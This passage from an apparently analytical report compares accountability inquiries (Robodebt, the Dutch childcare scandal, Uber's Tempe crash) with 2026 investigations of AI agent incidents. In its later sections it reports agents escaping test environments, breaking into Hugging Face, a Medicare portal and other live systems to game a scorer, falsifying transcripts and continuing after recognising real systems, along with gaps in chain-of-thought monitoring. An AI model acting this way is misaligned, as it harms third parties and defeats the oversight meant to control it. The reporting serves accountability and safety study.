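Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight (A$500 − 0.5 × A$900). Averaging therefore makes it look as if she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,850 although she owes nothing.

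Now suppose a man secretly earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while claiming the full benefit, and earns nothing for the rest of the year. He was entitled to no benefit and owes A$6,500. But his annual income is also A$26,000, so averaging gives him the same A$5,850 bill as the honest claimant.

Averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly change. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that it is a poor assumption that earnings are steady for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. To disprove the debt, the woman in the example would need evidence of her fortnightly earnings, possibly from several years earlier.

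Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Some witnesses at the inquiry were mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

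Lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 they advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was building the scheme. That department's own outline, written in June 2014, did not mention the law as an obstacle.

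Later warnings were public. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging and that several oversight agencies held inquiries. The scheme continued until November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled it unlawful.

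The false bills surprised the people who received them, but by 2017 no senior official could reasonably have called them unforeseeable. Existing checks had identified the fault without stopping the scheme. A tribunal decision settled one person's debt while the department kept sending the same kind of bill to others.

In August 2022, the Australian government established a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In its July 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes thought it remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was lawful.

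The Commission also found bad reasoning behind the scheme. According to passages of its report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, a discrepancy between two income figures does not necessarily mean an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each past year and had probably found most of the real overpayments. Later internal legal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that anyone with a debt produced by averaging must have failed to report a change in income, which could also justify a penalty.

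Many of the proposed reforms concern paperwork, which is sensible because legal advice went missing. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that budget funding proposals state whether the government's own solicitor had reviewed and agreed with any legal advice on the need for new legislation. It also wanted departments to document the assumptions behind any new scheme for recovering payments. A reviewer could at least have questioned the assumption that claimants earn the same amount every fortnight if it had been written down.

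Compensation took much longer. A settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020 led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. Lawyers for the victims appealed in September 2024, after the Commission's report, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS, a public broadcaster, puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.73 billion the government had claimed from the public.

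### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. To decide which applications to check, it used a model that scored each one by how likely it was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this a risk classification model. It selected people for investigation, whereas Robodebt calculated what people owed. What happened to the people it selected depended largely on officials and judges.

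Officials treated entitlement as all or nothing, so a parent who could not justify a small part of a claim might have to repay the whole allowance. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, gave the example of a family that had to repay €10,000 because it could not account for €10. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), he argued that the law did not require this and the courts should have refused to approve it.

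Under this rule, a modest bias in the model could do great damage. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families make small mistakes equally often, but the model flags 100 families in one group and 50 in the other. If one in five of the flagged families has made a mistake, 20 families in the first group and 10 in the second must each repay €10,000. The first group loses €200,000 and the second €100,000, although they were equally careful. Anyone looking only at the results might also conclude that the first group contained more cheats, and a model trained on those results would keep flagging it more often.

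Two childcare providers raised early concerns with the Dutch data protection authority (Dutch News, 2019). A daycare centre in Almere found that half its parents had lost their subsidy and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official was keeping records about parents with dual nationality. The tax office denied using nationality in this way.

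The authority's investigation contradicted the denial. According to its statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, the tax office broke the law in three ways:

- It kept dual-nationality data it did not need. In May 2018 its systems still listed about 1.4 million people as dual nationals.
- It used applicants' nationality in its search for organised fraud.
- It used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in the system that automatically marked applications as risky.

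The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021. In April 2022 it fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million for a wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which broke privacy law in six ways, as Dutch News (2022) reported. These fines moved public money between parts of the state, so the public finding of discrimination was probably the heavier penalty.

A parliamentary committee had already described what happened to the parents as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and had criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government, which had promised victims at least €30,000 each, resigned the following month. Registration for the compensation scheme closed at the end of 2023, but in 2025 officials were still working through claims from parents who had lost more than €30,000.

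The tax office says it deleted the dual-nationality data by mid-2020 and removed it from the risk model. But in its 2023 annual report the authority saw hardly any improvement and warned that discriminatory algorithms were still common in government agencies, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

The tax office is still in dispute with the regulator. In October 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom wrote about press reports that the regulator considered more than 50 of the office's algorithms illegal. The tax office called that conclusion exaggerated, saying the regulator's letter had only raised questions and doubts. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a state commission on discrimination, which the government created partly in response to the scandal, recommended pausing data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement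 until safeguards were in place.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

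| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted first no movement, then travel along the next lane |
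| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors worked, but every time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently tracking that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

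Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking within its set limits could prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of her movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed a great deal. After the crash,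 Uber changed the frequency of its radars and could then leave Volvo's system on.

### The operator, the company and the state

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she looked down for 26 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on her own, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

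Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. One would expect this from the laboratory studies of automation bias.

Uber also had reason to expect that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The change let Uber run more cars but left nobody else in the car to notice when the operator was looking at a phone.

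Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, though he had no experience in safety management. The company trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but its software could not predict that anyone would do so. Uber therefore relied on an operator it barely supervised to handle a danger it had foreseen.

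Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with an operator inside, or to explain how they would keep the operator attentive. The national road safety regulator asked developers to submit a safety assessment but did not require it, and had no process for judging whether the assessments were adequate. Rules requiring companies to report crashes of automated cars came later.

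The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, her judgement probably impaired by methamphetamine. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the sequence "predictable except for the exact time and place".

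### Who faced charges

The consequences were much less evenly spread.

| Party | NTSB's criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Did not watch the road | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Poor risk assessment and supervision | No criminal charge; settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona tests |
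| Arizona's transport department | Insufficient oversight of testing | No new rules for testing with an operator by November 2019 |

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor in a neighbouring county, decided not to charge Uber. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before. In her letter, Polk (2019) wrote that after a very thorough review her office had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she did not explain why. At Vasquez's sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

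Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits Vasquez only partly, because she had more control than the term suggests. She could have put down the phone, and she knew Uber banned its use. However, Uber controlled the software, staffing and cameras and could have reduced the danger in every test car at once, but no criminal court examined its decisions about them.

By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means a thorough public account of a company's failures may have no direct legal effect.

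An inquiry can still change behaviour. Uber restored the second operator, added a camera system that alerts supervisors when a driver looks away, created a safety department and removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Officials in Pennsylvania told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced their testing guidance, which calls for a second operator or extra training above 25 mph. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests, but when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test there as Uber had.

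### Inquiries as evidence

These investigations are the best available evidence of how a warning or a known risk passed through an organisation. No survey of Australian departments would have uncovered the legal advice of November 2014, and nobody outside Uber could have counted the operators it had caught using phones. Investigators who can demand records also don't have to rely on people's memories. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no activity.

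That power is of limited use to the public if the findings stay secret, as they have after a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Erfan (2026) relays that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes further than the officials did. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated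 Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Both could be true, since a person can approve a machine's bad recommendation. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). It had still not published them by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026), so AI's part in the strike remains unsettled.

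Who runs an inquiry therefore matters as much as its legal powers. In the Minab case, the Pentagon is examining its own conduct and decides what to release. The Robodebt Royal Commission held public hearings and was set up by a new government to examine the work of its political opponents. Ministers therefore had less reason to protect the people involved, though those people could more easily call the inquiry partisan. The volume of documents makes that charge hard to sustain against the main findings.

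Inquiries are weaker evidence about how common a problem is, because governments hold them after disasters. The Tempe crash alone can't show that a dedicated safety manager prevents crashes, because one would also need to know how many companies without a safety manager tested cars and killed nobody. If nine in ten developers had no safety manager in 2018, Uber's lack of one would be unsurprising. Hindsight adds to the difficulty, since investigators know which of the thousands of memos in an archive turned out to matter.

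The causal claims also vary in strength. Volvo could simulate the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, which comes close to an experiment. No similar test can show whether delivering the 2014 legal advice to the right department would have changed the outcome, and officials who ignored a tribunal for three years might well have ignored that advice too.

Finally, inquiries are slow. The Royal Commission reported eight years after Robodebt began and almost four years after it ended, too late to prevent any of the scheme's false bills. Someone who paid one in 2016 had to wait until 2026 for a court to approve the second round of compensation.

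## Company investigations: the AI agent incidents of 2026

A company can investigate its own AI system much faster than a royal commission can, because it already has the records. OpenAI published a technical report on its best-known incident of 2026 five weeks after admitting its role. But OpenAI decided which records outsiders could examine and which questions they could ask. The evidence from most of that year's other cases of AI agents leaving their test environments has the same strength and weakness.

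### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards built into its products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but many agents reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release.

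The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also misused a customer's account at another service and took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

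Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that cannot solve its problem, and gets no credit for saying so, has a strong incentive to find another way to a passing score. But OpenAI also quotes agents that read the others' messages, called the plan unethical and declined to join.

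Staff at OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
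| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on the same service | Staff began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up the latest alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same event, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

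The alert of 27 June is the most revealing entry in this record because responders knew by then that agents were communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have, and the test still continued. The events of July were therefore foreseeable, even if those of May were not. As with the Australian legal advice of 2014, somebody in the organisation had the information, but the people who could have acted on it either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it.

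### Missing monitors and a new rule for stopping

OpenAI might have caught the agents earlier with its chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag anything suspicious. The company ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

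That estimate may be too optimistic. For its review, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the July records are not a fair test of how the monitors would handle something new. More alerts would also have made little difference if the people on call had again decided to let the test run.

A new rule about stopping may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. After the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test could in effect continue unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

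OpenAI also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, locked away the research model and began training models to stop when a task is broken. It promised to specify who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. It also temporarily paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late September, despite the changes announced in August, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

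Outside pressure probably affected how much OpenAI published. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the first demands for more information, which OpenAI answered by promising a technical report. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences (IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

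The report appeared on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's July account. The instructions matter for assigning responsibility because they would show whether the agents disobeyed an order to stay inside the test environment, or whether OpenAI told them only to solve the problem and left out a restriction it could easily have included.

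### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR, the evaluation group, published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like this one. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to open the worst cases to investigations that outsiders would lead or at least review in depth. Investigators would establish what happened and what the agents were trying to achieve, look for the root cause in how the company had trained them, and judge whether the planned remedies addressed that cause. According to The Decoder, METR thought investigators would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

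A day later it agreed to a much smaller one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the test answers. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's technical report instead presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test.

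Hiding the answers better might have been enough of a remedy if the agents had only been trying to get the answers, but agents that go after whatever they identify as judging them would still have had a reason to attack.

The terms of the review left large gaps. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of its own investigation and planned remedies. The reviewers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

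These limits excluded the questions most important for accountability. The missed warning of late May came before the permitted dates, and the agreed questions did not cover how staff responded to the alert of 27 June, although it fell within those dates. The public must therefore rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the tests, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the matter.

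OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, except a general description of its scope and terms. OpenAI limited direct quotes from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty passages, compared with over 100 in a private version, and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's review, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wrote that nobody in any other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. METR's footnotes support part of this objection. The reviewers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgements during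 drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

The access was still useful because it let the reviewers check whether OpenAI had left out relevant records, which can mislead readers as much as redaction can. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When the reviewers reported that this set was incomplete, the company invited them back and added 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

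No outside body then had powers over the company like those of the NTSB or a royal commission, so the alternative to METR's review was probably no outside review. In Bovens's terms, METR was a weak forum because it could ask questions within limits and publish a judgement, but could not demand answers or impose consequences.

Any investigator, however independent, would have faced two further problems. First, the transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewers caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Second, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, as experiments in deceiving the scorer. The reviewers found no large-scale falsification,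 but the case supports keeping records that agents cannot alter, such as those Du and Chen propose.

### The Medicare portal

While checking older records after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found another case. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament at a senator's request.

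OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it told Services Australia, the agency responsible, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

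The agent had retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent had reached four Australian government systems in all. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

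Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He raised the matter with Altman and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). OpenAI apologised and said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

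OpenAI's delay in warning Services Australia was risky as well as discourteous, even though investigators naturally want to wait for the full facts. OpenAI knew about the weakness for four weeks before the agency did, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it, since it was still there when the agency tested for it in September. A two-line warning in August would have been enough to start repairs.

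The released emails are unusually good evidence because they show conduct that both OpenAI and the government had little reason to disclose. OpenAI used the public inbox, and government staff took nine days to pass the news upward. Parliament could ask for this correspondence, but no outsider could do the same with OpenAI's internal messages from August, which would show who decided to wait.

### One faulty test and four announcements

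In May 2026, Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that tests models for AI developers, ran exercises in an environment it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). In late July, Irregular told the developers involved. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also got out of Irregular's tests, and that Irregular regards all the breaches as a single issue.

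The four companies announced their cases separately, and Google was last. Fischer and Presta note that it confirmed the breaches in mid-September, nearly two months after Irregular's warning, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the few leading developers that had not yet disclosed a lapse.

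Because of the delay, anyone relying on the announcements would have counted four separate failures when there was one common fault. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would raise questions about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test raises questions about how companies manage a supplier. The delay also gave other customers of testing firms less reason to check their own arrangements in August.

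The supplier's mistake only partly explains the incidents. On 30 July Anthropic published a review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. But according to TechFeed, one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, concluded that it had probably reached a real system and carried on anyway. Anthropic later asked METR to investigate.

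Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Only a company with the full logs could supply the total, which is a strong argument for company investigations. But the rate applies to one kind of test in one year, and the six runs are only those that Anthropic's search found.

### Visa forms, a false tip and a research group's website

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures included the 20 visa applications. The company had taken about four months to notice the first one, and it told the State Department less than three weeks later.

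In July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer uses the case to show that an incident can involve several separate delays, such as the time until it is detected and the time until those affected are told. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police had marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

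Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened it by only a few days. To shorten it further, someone would have had to check sooner what the agents were sending out. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this harm but does not speed up detection.

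The research group Epoch AI reported the mildest case. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 during a safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's live website for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch staff, but accessed no private data. The account is useful because it comes from the organisation the agents targeted and records failed attempts, which companies have little incentive to publicise.

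In the table, detection is when the developer or tester found out about the incident. The delay to notice is the time from detection until the affected organisation heard about the incident or, in the Gemini case, until the public did.

| Incident | Delay to detection | Delay to notice | Who investigated | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in | Same day | OpenAI and its advisers; Hugging Face; METR and Redwood Research within set limits | Technical reports by both companies and an outside review |
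| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | OpenAI; Australian agencies | OpenAI's account and apology; government emails |
| Gemini | About 2 months | About 7 weeks (public) | Irregular and Google | Google's confirmation of a press report |
| Visa applications | About 4 months for the first | Under 3 weeks | Anthropic | A company account that did not name the agencies |
| False police tip | About 2 months | Under 3 weeks | Anthropic | The same company account |
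| Epoch's website | Under 7 weeks from event to publication | Included in the same 7 weeks | Epoch AI, with Trajectory Labs | An incident report |

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face depends on the start date. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what it was dealing with if the count starts in late May, when agents first reached the internet without permission. A company that chooses the start date of its own investigation can therefore make itself look much quicker or slower.

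### What outsiders can find without the logs

These investigations give much more detail on what the agents did than any court or newspaper could have obtained by itself, but they are much weaker evidence about the companies' decisions. For example, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

The published cases are also a selection. *AI 測試驚傳失控越界 自主嘗試存取研究機構官網* (葉, 2026) attributes at least 21 publicly reported incidents between July and mid-October to models from the leading developers. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh. Many of those episodes may be trivial, such as an agent looking up an answer it should have worked out. But the companies decide which ones to describe,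 so nobody outside can tell whether the published cases are the worst, the most typical or the ones that somebody else was about to reveal.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Outsiders can get some of this information without a company's permission. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, searched the public records of two web services that agents had apparently used to send requests. They found signs of two crude, unsuccessful attempts to break in, one at the US Department of Education and the other at Canada's national library and archives. They also found aggressive probing of other government sites, including the White House's,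 but no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

This kind of work does not depend on a developer's goodwill, and it can show that a company's list of incidents is incomplete. But it detects only agents that leave traces in a public record. Cable and colleagues could see the requests but not the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they write only that AI agents "appear" to have been responsible.

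## Incident records: public databases and compulsory reporting

Cable and colleagues could find only agents that had left traces in a public record. Public incident databases have a similar limit, because most of their entries begin with something a journalist noticed. Governments can fill this gap by requiring companies to report incidents, as regulators of cars and medical devices already do. AI developers have only recently faced such requirements, and California officials decided that the state's rules did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported.

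### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article or other published account of an AI system causing harm or nearly doing so. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and file all accounts of it under one number.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles, pick out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and group those that seem to concern the same event. The software can process far more articles than a team of editors, but it makes mistakes an editor would catch, such as treating one event as two.

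Public databases and compulsory reporting both leave open what counts as one incident. Robodebt, which sent false debts to more than 400,000 people, can be a single entry, as can the bad advice Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer. The break-ins during Irregular's tests could be counted as one incident or four.

### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. That does not show that AI became more dangerous to use, because three things determine the count:

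recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × chance that someone notices and records the harm

Assuming the chance of recording stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if people used AI twice as much in 2025, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. Nobody has a good figure for the number of uses, let alone one that sensibly weighs a chatbot question against the use of a surgical robot.

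The chance that an incident is recorded is even harder to estimate. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer of 2026. One press count listed at least 21 publicly reported incidents for roughly that period. If the true number was 210, the public heard about one in ten, and if it was 2,100, about one in a hundred.

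The chance that a harm is reported also depends on the kind of harm. A robotaxi that hits someone will be on the local news that evening. For years, the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gave Black patients scores that were too low, and no individual patient could have noticed, because nobody sees the score they should have had. A database built from press reports will therefore overrepresent sudden, visible failures relative to slow, statistical ones.

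The OECD tried to correct for growing press interest by comparing incidents with all the AI-related events its monitor detected, and found that the ratio stayed stable. Much of the rise in its raw count of incidents therefore probably reflects growth in AI news of every kind. The comparison does not account for how much AI is used, so it cannot show whether a given use became safer.

The databases are much better at showing that a kind of failure is possible, since one well-documented case is enough. An airline that launches a chatbot today can look up *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, so it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen a wrong answer about refunds.

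### What 480 incidents can show

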